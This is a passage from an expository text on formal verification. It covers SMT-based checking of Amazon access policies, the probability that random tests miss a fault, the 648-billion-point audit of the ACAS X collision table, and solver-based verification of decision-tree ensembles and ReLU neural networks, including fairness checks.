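Text has even more possible values. Amazon's access policies can contain wildcards that match any sequence of characters, so no loop could try every request. By 2022, Amazon's checks of these policies generated about a billion SMT queries a day, up from a thousand five years earlier. Newer figures cover more than access policies, so they don't show how much policy checking has grown. According to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, the solver cvc5 alone handles about a billion calls a day, including checks of AI-written text against company rules. Amazon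 Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty*, published in 2026, reports that the services of the company's automated reasoning group together process billions of queries a day.

Amazon also found a way to report results for groups of requests instead of single requests. If a policy names two networks and two organisations, Amazon's software treats "any other" as a third value for each, which gives nine groups. It then uses the solver to check which groups can get access, and splits a group further only where necessary. This is the method of cutting a grid at the rule's own thresholds, but with a solver query instead of a test for each cell. The customer reads a few findings, such as "anyone in this organisation has access", and decides whether each is intentional.

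### The chance that random tests miss a fault

Many companies test a sample of inputs and skip the rest. Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of the cells and each test picks a cell at random. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*. The tests are independent, so all *n* of them miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati apply this to a prohibition that wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 requests. Here *p* is 1/1,500, and 1,000 random tests miss the mistake with probability (1 − 1/1,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51. Finding the mistake with 95 percent probability would take about 4,500 tests.

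In one actual case, a prohibition on who may receive notices about refilling stock wrongly blocked 20 of 794,250 requests. A thousand random tests would have a 97.5 percent chance of missing all 20, and a 95 percent chance of finding at least one would require about 119,000 tests. At that point, checking all 794,250 requests is simpler and takes a fraction of a second.

In the loan rule, 656 of the 206,640 pairs violate monotonicity, so a test of 1,000 random pairs will miss the flaw about 4 percent of the time. These figures assume that the tester picks cells uniformly. If the tests come from past loan applications, *p* is the share of applications that trigger the fault. If nobody with the critical combination applied in a given year, that share is zero, even if many such people apply the next year.

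*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer* (2026) compared sampling with solving on 832 small sets of clinical rules. An exhaustive search without a solver established that 612 of them violated a safety requirement. Z3 found all 612 in an average of 3 milliseconds each and raised no false alarms. A thousand random tests per rule set missed 43. The random tests found every violation that required up to four conditions to coincide, but only 56.5 percent of those that required six and 35.7 percent of those that required twelve, because each further condition makes *p* smaller.

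Of the 43 missed violations, 27 appeared only after a particular sequence of visits. In some of these, the software dropped a patient's documented need for social support before anyone had dealt with it. The solver and the exhaustive search agreed in all 832 cases, which is good evidence that the solver and the translation worked. The study doesn't show that these rule sets needed a solver, because the exhaustive search could settle them too.

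### When the solver gives up or gets it wrong

If a query returns unknown or times out, the auditor can often resolve it by splitting it into smaller queries. One query might cover new customers and another existing customers. If both return unsat, the property holds for all customers. The auditor can also try another solver or use a loop to check any unresolved part.

A company that relies on automatic checks has to decide in advance how to treat a timeout. If a query about a customer's stored data takes longer than 30 seconds, Amazon's Zelkova treats the data as publicly accessible as a precaution. The software that blocks public access may then lock out people who should have access. When Amazon tried a new version of cvc5, it timed out on some queries that an older solver had answered, so an update could have cut off customers who had changed nothing. Amazon now runs several solvers at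 once and uses the first answer. This makes timeouts rarer, but every solver has to be correct.

Solvers contain bugs. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, generated many test formulas and compared the answers that different solvers gave to each. They found 43 bugs in Z3 and cvc5 that the developers confirmed, and 40 of these were fixed by publication. The most serious bugs in verification tools are soundness bugs, which can make a tool accept something false. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports several, since fixed by the developers, in commercial programs that compare chip designs with C code. Companies rely on these programs when they approve a design.

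Many solver bugs are unlikely to affect a loan rule. Sun and colleagues describe one in cvc5's functions for sequences, a recent extension, that arose only when the formula also contained a seemingly irrelevant "there exists". The loan formula uses whole numbers and simple comparisons, which solvers handle with some of their oldest and most heavily used code. The auditor can detect a wrong sat by replaying the counterexample, but a wrong unsat comes with no counterexample to replay and looks the same as a successful proof.

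A certificate, a file containing the steps of the solver's proof, is a stronger safeguard than a second solver. For the ban on approvals after two missed payments, the steps would be that an exception needs *m* ≥ 2, that it also needs *m* ≤ 1, and that no number satisfies both. A proof checker verifies each step. It doesn't search for the proof, so it can be much smaller and simpler than the solver. If it accepts the certificate, bugs in the solver no longer matter.

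Such certificates are well established for purely Boolean formulas, and their checkers can be proved correct in Lean. Certificates for hard problems can be enormous. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) presents a tool that checks the certificate while the solver is still producing it, so nobody has to store the whole file. In the largest experiment, on a geometry problem, the tool processed 174 terabytes, vastly more than a certificate for the loan rule would take up.

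Certificates for SMT are less complete, because the checker also has to verify steps that involve arithmetic and other kinds of data. *Lean-SMT* (2025) checks proofs from cvc5 in Lean and supports about 200 proof rules. When it was published, it did not cover fixed-width integers, floating-point numbers or text. It could therefore handle a loan formula that uses ordinary whole numbers, but not one that represents income as a 16-bit integer, as the program does. For fixed-width integers, the auditor can translate each bit into a true-or-false variable and check a certificate for the resulting Boolean formula, but that check doesn't cover the translation.

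Checkers can have errors too. *count-catcher* (2026), which turns certificates for solution counts into Lean theorems, compares two existing checkers for these counts. The one with a correctness proof returned the right number every time, while the one written in C without a proof was wrong on seven problems. If a solver reports 656 violations of monotonicity in the loan rule, the auditor can confirm the number with a loop.

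## An aircraft collision table checked at 648 billion points

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used a loop to check, at 648,591,384,375 points, the advice that ACAS X gives pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the system that large passenger aircraft carry today. Both systems are a last resort when pilots and air traffic controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

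The program checked those points by explicit enumeration, like the loop over the loan rule's cells, and used no SMT solver. It put numbers into a formula at each point and compared the results. This system is harder than the loan rule because the grid points are samples of continuous quantities such as distance and speed, and because whether an outcome is acceptable depends on how two aircraft and a pilot behave over the following seconds.

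### Advice from a table of scores

ACAS X can issue 16 advisories for a single threat, all concerning vertical speed, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend". It can also report "clear of conflict", which requires no action from the pilot. TCAS derives its advice from the geometry of flight paths. For ACAS X, the developers built a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next movement of the two aircraft. A program then scored each advisory by its average outcome, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The scores are stored in a table, and in flight the system picks the advisory with the best score.

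A near collision means that two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The auditors checked whether the table ever gives an advisory that could end in a near collision when another advisory would provably prevent one. They chose this weaker property over requiring that near collisions never happen, because two aircraft that meet head-on at the same height may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help.

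### The proof before the loop

Infinitely many flights can start from each grid point, so the team first worked out a safe region for each advisory. A safe region is the set of situations in which a pilot who obeys the advisory cannot have a near collision.

Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that speed, and then climbs at least that fast. Let *v* be the aircraft's present vertical speed, *u* the advised speed and *a* the minimum acceleration. If *v* is below *u*, the lowest path an obedient pilot can fly is

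```
height(t) = v·t + a·t²/2            while t < (u − v)/a
height(t) = u·t − (u − v)²/(2a)     afterwards
```

Suppose the other aircraft, the intruder, flies level at horizontal distance *r* and relative height *h*, and the two approach head-on at speed *c*. The advisory is safe if, at every time *t* from now on,

|*r* − *c*·*t*| > 500 or *h* < height(*t*) − 100

In words, the intruder is always either more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet below. If both aircraft start level at the same height and close at 800 feet per second, the climbing aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet, so the advisory is safe at distances of about 4,950 feet or more. If the pilot takes three seconds to react and the aircraft may accelerate downwards at a third of gravity during that time, the required distance grows to about 14,150 feet.

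The words "at every time" still cover infinitely many moments. General algorithms can eliminate those words but tend to produce enormous formulas, so Jeannin and colleagues derived the borders of the safe regions by hand, as pieces of parabolas and straight lines. They then used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous movement, to prove that the explicit formula is equivalent to the original condition and that no near collision can occur in the model as long as every advisory satisfies the formula. All the numbers are fixed at a grid point, so an SMT solver would have had nothing to search for there.

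### Seven inputs

The grid comes from the table itself, whose designers stored scores for the following values:

| Input | Number of values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 | 0 to 2,500 feet per second |
| Direction of that movement | 37 | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Horizontal distance | 101 | 0 to 200,000 feet |
| Own vertical speed | 25 | 10,000 feet per minute down to 10,000 up |
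| Intruder's vertical speed | 25 | the same |
| Relative height | 45 | 8,000 feet below to 8,000 above |
| Previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 | a list of states |

The number of points is 187 × 37 × 101 × 25 × 25 × 45 × 33 = 648,591,384,375. (The 2015 paper swaps the numbers for speed and direction, which does not affect the product.) The values are closer together where the danger is greater. For instance, relative heights are 50 feet apart up to 400 feet, while the last step is 4,000 feet.

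An auditor can drop age from the loan rule because no condition mentions it, but Jeannin and colleagues could not reduce the table this way because any entry may differ arbitrarily from its neighbours. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with more general conditions, which took about eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each.

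### What the 97.7 percent counts

With a pilot delay of three seconds, 15,160,434,734 points, or 2.3 percent, were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advisory failed the safety condition although another advisory satisfied it. The results list the other 633,430,949,641 points, or 97.7 percent, as "safe or unresolvable". A point is unresolvable if no advisory satisfies the condition, so the 97.7 percent includes any points where the aircraft will collide whatever the pilot does.

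The 2015 results don't separate safe points from unresolvable ones. The 2016 paper gives separate figures for about 196 billion points at which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". For the three-second delay, it reports 11.6 billion unresolvable points and 15.0 billion counterexamples, which are 5.9 and 7.6 percent of the points checked. The number of counterexamples is almost the same as in 2015, but the percentage is three times as high because the grid is smaller.

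With a pilot who reacts at once, the 2015 share of "safe or unresolvable" points was 97.6 percent, slightly lower than with the delay. A longer delay can raise this share without making flying safer, because it leaves some situations without any safe advisory, and those situations then stop counting as counterexamples.

The grid gives every point the same weight, so 97.7 percent is not a probability of safety. Two of the 25 vertical speeds are 10,000 feet per minute, one up and one down, and they account for 8 percent of the grid, although Jeannin and colleagues give 5,000 as the limit in a typical encounter. The remaining 2.3 percent may include harmless cases, since an advisory can fail the condition without leading to a near collision.

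### A level-off into the intruder's path

In one counterexample, two aircraft fly towards each other, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both continue, they reach the same height well before they pass each other, and they pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically after 22 seconds.

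The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys immediately, the aircraft levels off about 155 feet above its starting height. When the two aircraft meet, the intruder has descended to about 90 feet above that same starting height, so they pass only 67 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table and attributed this mainly to inaccurate estimates of the horizontal timing. The developers began improving the part of the system that makes those estimates.

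Simulation could also find such problems. The 2016 paper describes a very similar case and adds that the ACAS X developers had independently discovered the behaviour in simulations. But the exhaustive comparison gave the developers billions more cases from which to build tests, and *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2017) reports that standard simulation and testing had missed hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions in early versions.

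### Between the grid points

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. Between points, ACAS X interpolates: it takes a weighted average of each advisory's scores at the surrounding points and picks the advisory with the best average. Here is an invented example with one input and three advisories:

| Advisory | Score at left point | Score halfway | Score at right point |
|---|---|---|---|
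| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Do not climb | 6 | 6 | 6 |

"Do not climb" has the best score in the middle fifth of the interval but at neither end. An audit of the two grid points would check "climb" on the left and "descend" on the right, but not the "do not climb" advisory a pilot receives in the middle. The table is not cell-constant, so the theorem about cells does not extend the 2015 results to inputs between grid points. The 2016 paper therefore describes the comparison as a thorough test and not a verification.

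Jeannin and colleagues proposed checking whole cells instead. Six of the inputs are continuous, so each cell has 2⁶ = 64 corners. The grid has about 560 billion cells. The easy cells are those where one advisory has the best score at every corner. Interpolation applies the same weights to all advisories, so that advisory is also the best everywhere inside the cell. Jeannin and colleagues conclude that checking the corners of these cells is enough. That also requires the safe region to have no gap between safe corners, which a complete proof would have to establish for cells of this size.

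Where the corners disagree, the auditor looks for an advisory that is unsafe somewhere in the cell and scores best somewhere in the cell. If there is none, the cell is safe under the model. If there is one, the auditor flags the cell. The flag may be a false alarm, because the advisory may be unsafe in one part of the cell and best in another. The auditor can then sample the cell more closely or divide it into smaller cells and check again.

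An auditor could use an SMT solver to search the cell for a point where an unsafe advisory has the best score. However, interpolation over six inputs multiplies unknowns together, which solvers tend to handle slowly. As of 2016, Jeannin and colleagues had not yet checked whole regions. They planned to do so with simpler optimisation problems that can raise false alarms but cannot miss an unsafe cell.

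### A guarantee for a model of flight

Even a complete check of the cells would establish safety only for aircraft that behave as the model assumes. In the 2015 model, neither aircraft turns, and the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed. This excludes an intruder whose own collision avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend. The model also assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, but real sensors have errors.

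The model behind the safe regions also includes a pilot who follows the advisory within a set delay and with at least a minimum acceleration. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting advice. A proof that the TCAS advice was safe to follow would not have covered a pilot who followed the controller instead.

The comparison also omitted some of ACAS X's own software. After interpolation, the system can adjust the scores, for example because the ground is near or because another aircraft with ACAS X needs a compatible advisory. Including these adjustments would have made the calculation several orders of magnitude larger. The comparison also left out a recently added advisory, "multi-threat level-off" (MTLO), for encounters with more than one intruder.

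The developers objected most to how the 2015 analysis treated later corrections. It assumes that the pilot follows an advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens or reverses it seconds later if necessary. The developers therefore considered many of the counterexamples false alarms. In the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues introduced "safeable" advisories, which are either safe or can still become safe through a later advisory. This reduced the counterexamples from billions to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

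In one remaining case, the two aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, both descending and closing slowly. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The aircraft receiving it is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest later advisory is 2,500, so descending faster would not be enough to escape. Reversing the descent later would be too late, though an immediate "do not descend" would have worked.

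The spread from 32 to 899 million shows how much the result depends on the model. Both figures use the same table and grid, and both assume that the pilot starts to follow the first advisory after five seconds and the next one after seven. The lower figure assumes almost no vertical acceleration before the pilot reacts, and the higher one allows up to half the acceleration due to gravity. The proved formulas hold for any such values, so the team could change the assumptions and rerun the loop without a new proof.

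### Coordinated aircraft and adversarial intruders

Kouskoulas and colleagues then developed formulas that also cover turning aircraft and intruders that change their vertical speed. They calculate the highest and lowest altitude each aircraft could reach at every moment. If these ranges stay far enough apart whenever the aircraft might be close horizontally, the encounter is safe. The team proved this in another theorem prover, Coq, and applied it to Run 15, the intended final version of ACAS X. (The 2015 audit used Run 13.)

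This time both aircraft had ACAS X and received coordinated advisories, but the team still assumed straight horizontal paths. They checked 589,560 points, less than a millionth of the earlier number, and found 29,295 counterexamples. In simulations of the full system, 3,301 of these ended in a near collision, all with the aircraft closing at only 10 to 200 feet per second. At 100 feet per second, two aircraft can stay within 500 feet of each other for ten seconds, and ACAS X had not properly accounted for such long encounters. I find these results more informative than the billions of counterexamples from 2015, because the simulations included what the table comparison had left out and the failures had a common cause that the developers could address.

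Kouskoulas and colleagues gave up on proving the whole system safe because some known counterexamples would remain. ACAS X also had no precise list of requirements. Its informal goal was to be safer than TCAS and issue fewer alerts, and a system can meet that goal and still give avoidable bad advice in some situations.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) extend the earlier work on safe regions in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They treat an encounter as a game in which the intruder may change its vertical speed or direction at the worst possible moment, and prove conditions under which the other aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. The proofs require a limit on the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

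### ACAS X in 2026

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. FlightGlobal reported that European rules have accepted ACAS Xa, the variant for large aircraft, as an alternative to the current version of TCAS since March 2025. But nobody had deployed it in Europe by June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). In the United States, only entirely new aircraft designs will have to carry it. A product manager at the equipment maker ACSS told AIN that he therefore expected it to be in use between 2035 and 2040. ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu in 2027. This variant is for uncrewed aircraft, and researchers have also turned its table into neural networks.

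A collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, has increased the pressure to move faster. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended requiring ACAS X on all aircraft that must now carry TCAS. In November 2026, congressional leaders agreed in principle on a different requirement, that aircraft that broadcast their position also carry a receiver that shows nearby traffic (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). Congress had not yet passed the law.

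The Washington collision happened below the altitude at which TCAS stops issuing its advisories. The NTSB therefore also wants the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely alert pilots at lower altitudes. The 2015 audit can't settle that question, because it left out the score adjustments that ACAS X makes near the ground.

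## Decision trees and neural networks written as formulas

People wrote the four lines of the loan rule by hand. A bank could instead use a learned model, which a program produces by fitting it to data on past loans. Perhaps nobody can explain why the model has its particular thresholds, but it is still a fixed procedure, and for several common types of model a short program can translate it into a formula. The difficulties are the size of the formula and the time the solver needs.

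### Trees and sums of trees

A decision tree is easier than a neural network to write as a formula. Like the loan rule, it becomes a nested if-then-else. Each path through the tree is a list of comparisons, such as "fewer than three missed payments and an income of at least 2,950 euros", and every input that satisfies them gets the outcome at the end of the path. A tree with 121 leaves, like the digit classifier that Simas audited on two sets of inputs, is equivalent to a table of 121 rows, and no input matches more than one.

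An ensemble adds up many trees. Each tree contributes a number, and the model's prediction depends on whether the sum is above a threshold. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked ensembles that predict where the ground will slide sideways, towards a riverbank or another open edge, when an earthquake liquefies the soil. The inputs are the depth of the groundwater in metres (*w*), the distance to the nearest open edge in kilometres (*d*), the slope, and the strength of the shaking as a fraction of gravity (*p*). Kumar explains the method with a toy model of two trees:

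```
tree1 = if w < 2.5 then (if p < 0.42 then  0.3 else 0.5)
                   else (if p < 0.42 then -0.1 else 0.05)
tree2 = if d < 1.0 then 0.2 else -0.3
```

The model predicts spreading if tree1 + tree2 is above 0. Suppose it must never do so where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. The solver searches for an exception by assuming *w* > 5, so the first tree can only give −0.1 or 0.05. If it gives 0.05 and the second tree gives 0.2, the sum is 0.25. The result is therefore sat, with a counterexample such as *w* = 5.5, *d* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.45.

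The four leaves of one tree and the two leaves of the other make eight combinations. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each would make about 10¹⁵⁰, but most of these are impossible because they require contradictory conditions, such as groundwater both shallower than 2.5 metres and deeper than 5. Counting comparisons gives a better limit. Kumar's main model has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total, and therefore 2,280 comparisons. Spread over four inputs, these comparisons divide the input space into at most 571⁴ boxes, about 106 billion, which is fewer than the points in the ACAS X table. With twenty inputs, the same number of comparisons would allow about 10⁴¹ boxes, and only a symbolic check would be practical.

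### Four requirements for an earthquake model

Kumar trained the models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and used Z3 to check four requirements over the whole range of the data:

- Deep water: no predicted spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- Shaking: stronger shaking never lowers the model's score, all else being equal.
- Distance: no predicted spreading more than 2.5 kilometres from an open edge if the shaking is below 0.35 of gravity.
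- Flat ground: the same as the distance requirement, but only where the slope is below 0.1 percent.

The flat-ground requirement holds whenever the distance requirement does, so checking it only shows how far a failure extends. Kumar tested XGBoost models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). XGBoost is a widely used program for building ensembles of trees. An EBM adds up one curve per input and one surface per pair of inputs, all made of flat steps, so it can also be written as a long if-then-else. Kumar repaired the models by using an option in both programs that forces the score to move in only one direction as an input rises.

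| Model | Accuracy on new sites | Deep water | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| XGBoost, three inputs constrained | 69.3% | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| EBM, all four inputs constrained | 67.2% | fails | holds | holds | holds |

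The constraints lowered accuracy by 9.6 to 13.2 percentage points. That is a large drop, because a model that always predicted "no spreading" would satisfy all four requirements and be right about 58 percent of the time, since that share of the sites had no spreading.

Even the most constrained model narrowly fails the deep-water requirement, giving a 50.3 percent probability of spreading at a depth of 5.003 metres. A constraint on direction ensures that deeper water never raises the score, but not that the score is below the threshold once the depth reaches 5 metres.

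I think meeting three of the requirements would reduce accuracy less than the table suggests. A line of code after the model could replace the prediction with "no spreading" wherever the water is deep, or wherever the site is far from an edge and the shaking is weak. Kumar mentions this kind of repair as future work. Only four of the 7,291 sites meet the conditions of the distance requirement, and none of them had any spreading, so an override there would barely affect the measured accuracy. Meeting the shaking requirement reduces accuracy more. Kumar also compared 33 variants of the models and found none that combined full compliance with an accuracy above 80 percent, but that comparison measured compliance only with the shaking requirement, on 120 sampled profiles.

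Proving the shaking requirement for the constrained XGBoost model took 480 seconds when the formula contained two copies of the whole ensemble. Kumar then checked each tree separately, which took 0.6 seconds for all 100. If no tree's contribution falls as the shaking increases, the sum of the contributions can't fall either. But a tree can fail this check even when the whole model meets the requirement. For example, if one tree falls by 1 at some threshold and another rises by 2 at the same threshold, the first tree fails although their sum rises by 1.

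Kumar also ran the unconstrained XGBoost model on a uniform grid of 1.6 billion points, which took 184 seconds, and found no violation of the distance requirement. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds, between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from the edge. The grid missed it because the nearest distances it tested were 2.496 and 2.513 kilometres. Testing one point in each of the model's own boxes would have found the violation. At the same speed, even 106 billion boxes would take less than four hours.

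### A network with two units

The simplest neural networks consist of layers of units. Each unit computes *z*, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, *z*), a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). In a solver's language, this function is `(ite (> z 0) z 0)`. The unit is either on (*z* > 0, output *z*) or off (*z* ≤ 0, output 0). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, only sums and multiplications by constants remain. A ReLU network is therefore a finite set of linear formulas, each valid in its own region of the input space.

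Here is an invented network for the bank, where *x* is the monthly income in thousands of euros, from 0 to 10, and *m* is the number of missed payments, from 0 to 5:

```
unit1 = max(0, x - m - 2)
unit2 = max(0, x - 5)
score = unit1 - unit2          (approve if score ≥ 1)
```

It's not obvious from these lines whether an applicant with three or more missed payments can get an approval. Going through the four cases settles it:

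| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Region | Score | When the score reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ m + 2 and x ≤ 5 | 0 | never |
| on | off | x > m + 2 and x ≤ 5 | x − m − 2 | x ≥ m + 3, which requires m ≤ 2 |
| off | on | x ≤ m + 2 and x > 5 | 5 − x | never |
| on | on | x > m + 2 and x > 5 | 3 − m | m ≤ 2 |

Every approval requires *m* ≤ 2, so the property holds for all incomes in the range, including amounts between whole euros.

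A higher income never turns an approval into a rejection in this network, but it can lower the score. An applicant with four missed payments scores 0 with an income of 5,000 euros and −1 with 6,000 euros, and is rejected in both cases. An auditor who requires the score to be monotone in income, as Kumar did for shaking, will report a violation, but an auditor who requires only the outcome to be monotone will not.

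A small change in the weights can also break the requirement on outcomes. If the score were unit1 − 2 × unit2, an applicant with no missed payments would be approved at 7,000 euros but not at 8,000.

### Why the cases multiply

A network with *n* units has 2ⁿ possible on-off patterns. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test for verifiers, are based on the collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Each has 300 units and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns. Many patterns never occur. For example, in a single layer with two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 regions, each with one pattern. The number of regions grows much faster with more inputs and more layers.

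Verifiers compute bounds to avoid checking many cases. For an applicant with at least three missed payments and an income of at most 5,000 euros, the weighted sum in unit 1 is at most 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. The unit is off for all these applicants, so the score can't exceed 0, and the verifier can skip the case where the unit is on. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the range of an input, or splits a unit into its on and off cases, and computes the bounds again for each part.

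No such technique is known to work quickly on every network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with showing that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property stated in linear inequalities is NP-complete. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write that the running time of exact methods grows exponentially with network size in the worst case.

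The problem is in NP because a claimed violation is easy to check. Given the list of units that are on, the check reduces to a set of linear inequalities, which a program can solve quickly.

Verifying a neural network is as hard as any problem in NP because a network can represent any formula made of true-or-false variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test networks built this way. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The condition "A or not B or C", for example, can become a unit max(0, *b* − *a* − *c*), which outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. Other units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1 so that the property can exclude them. The network then has a violating input exactly when the formula has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on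 all networks would also be fast on all satisfiability problems.

Counting violations is harder still: it is #P-hard, like counting the requests that an access policy permits. In the same construction, each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a method for counting a network's violating inputs could count the solutions of any such formula. Listing all the violating inputs is no easier, since the length of the list gives the count.

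### Equal treatment in networks of up to 318 units

In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan checked 25 networks of 10 to 318 units for equal treatment by age, sex or race. The networks were trained on bank marketing, credit and census data, and many came from Kaggle, a website where programmers share models. As with the loan rule, the formula needs two copies of the network, and each applicant may be anywhere in the input space.

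Z3 alone settled one of the 25 networks in 30 hours. Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, divides the input space into 201 to 16,000 regions, depending on the data. In each region it computes bounds, removes the units that are always off, and gives the smaller network to Z3 with a limit of 100 seconds. Fairify settled 19 of the 25 networks within half an hour each, and three more with twice the time and smaller regions.

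All 22 results were violations. Fairify needs only one counterexample to show that a network treats people unequally, but it has to finish every region to prove equal treatment. In the half-hour runs, it reached 3,020 of about 197,000 regions. It found violations in 1,151 of them, proved equal treatment in 1,735 and left 134 undecided. For most of the census networks, it finished less than 1 percent of the regions. "19 of 25 settled" is therefore a good result for finding discrimination, but it is little evidence of how often Fairify could rule discrimination out.

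Some of the regional proofs apply only to a reduced network, not to the original. If Z3 ran out of time, Fairify also removed units that had stayed off in 1,000 random trials and seemed unlikely ever to switch on. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers deploy the reduced network instead, and report no loss of accuracy.

The counterexamples can also be odd. One consists of two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in a protected attribute. This proves that the network violates the property as written, but it doesn't show whether the same happens to a 40-year-old, which a bank might want to know.

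*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) presents PyFair, a tool that joins the two copies into one larger network whose output is 1 if the two predictions differ. PyFair then explores this network path by path, much as CUTECat explores a tax law, except that the on-off states of the units define the paths. With several protected attributes considered at once, it found violations in 15 of 17 networks from the Fairify study.

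In one of the two exceptions, PyFair found no violation in a credit network with 24 units, but Fairify had reported violations in two of that network's 201 regions. Huang and colleagues rightly count a run that finds no violation as inconclusive unless the tool has exhausted every path.

They also tested whether PyFair could prove equal treatment where it certainly holds. They took five credit networks and set every weight attached to the applicant's age to zero. PyFair proved the two smallest networks, with 24 and 23 units, fair in 40 and 1,798 seconds. The other three, with 64 to 138 units, were still undecided at the 1,800-second limit. This case doesn't need a solver, because the weights show that age cannot affect the result, just as the loan rule's conditions show that it ignores age. An auditor should look for such shortcuts before starting a search.

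Retraining reduced discrimination in a census network but did not eliminate it. Random changes to protected attributes altered 9.33 percent of predictions before retraining and between 1.00 and 2.61 percent afterwards, depending on the method. PyFair still found a violation in every retrained version.

### What the verification competition measures

Specialised verifiers can handle much larger networks than these, though they mostly check a different kind of property. They compete each year in VNN-COMP. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 sets, with 3,618 queries about 553 networks. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored zero.

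The winner was α,β-CROWN, which computes bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases where necessary. Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Another entrant, NeuralSAT, follows the design of SMT solvers like Z3 but replaces the arithmetic component with one made for neural networks.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier with 150,528 input values, and some queries about it allowed only one pixel to change. One set of problems used two vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models. They were deliberately small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

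The proposer of one set of competition problems trained six image classifiers with methods that make networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN, the best verifier, on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN settled 95 percent of the 60,000 queries. Timeouts varied from 1.3 percent of queries for one network to 14.3 percent for another. Success rates in the competition itself would be a poor guide to everyday use, because many proposers remove the queries that simple methods can solve.

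Nearly all of these image queries are local, meaning that the verifier checks whether the classifier's label for one chosen image can change when each pixel value changes by at most a small amount. For the most accurate of the six classifiers, the limit was 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. This network labelled 85.4 percent of the test images correctly. For 60.3 percent of the test images, the verifier could prove that the label was correct and that no permitted change would alter it.

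That figure applies only to the test images and their neighbourhoods, not to the whole input space. Each test image has 3,072 values, so about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images are possible. Changing each value by at most one step gives about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants of a single image. Ten thousand such neighbourhoods cover a negligible share of the possible images.

Local properties are easier to check because, within a small neighbourhood of an input, most units stay on or stay off, which leaves few cases to split. They are also easy to write down. Nobody has a formula for "every picture of a cat", but anyone can take a picture that people have labelled as a cat and require the network to give nearby pictures the same label.

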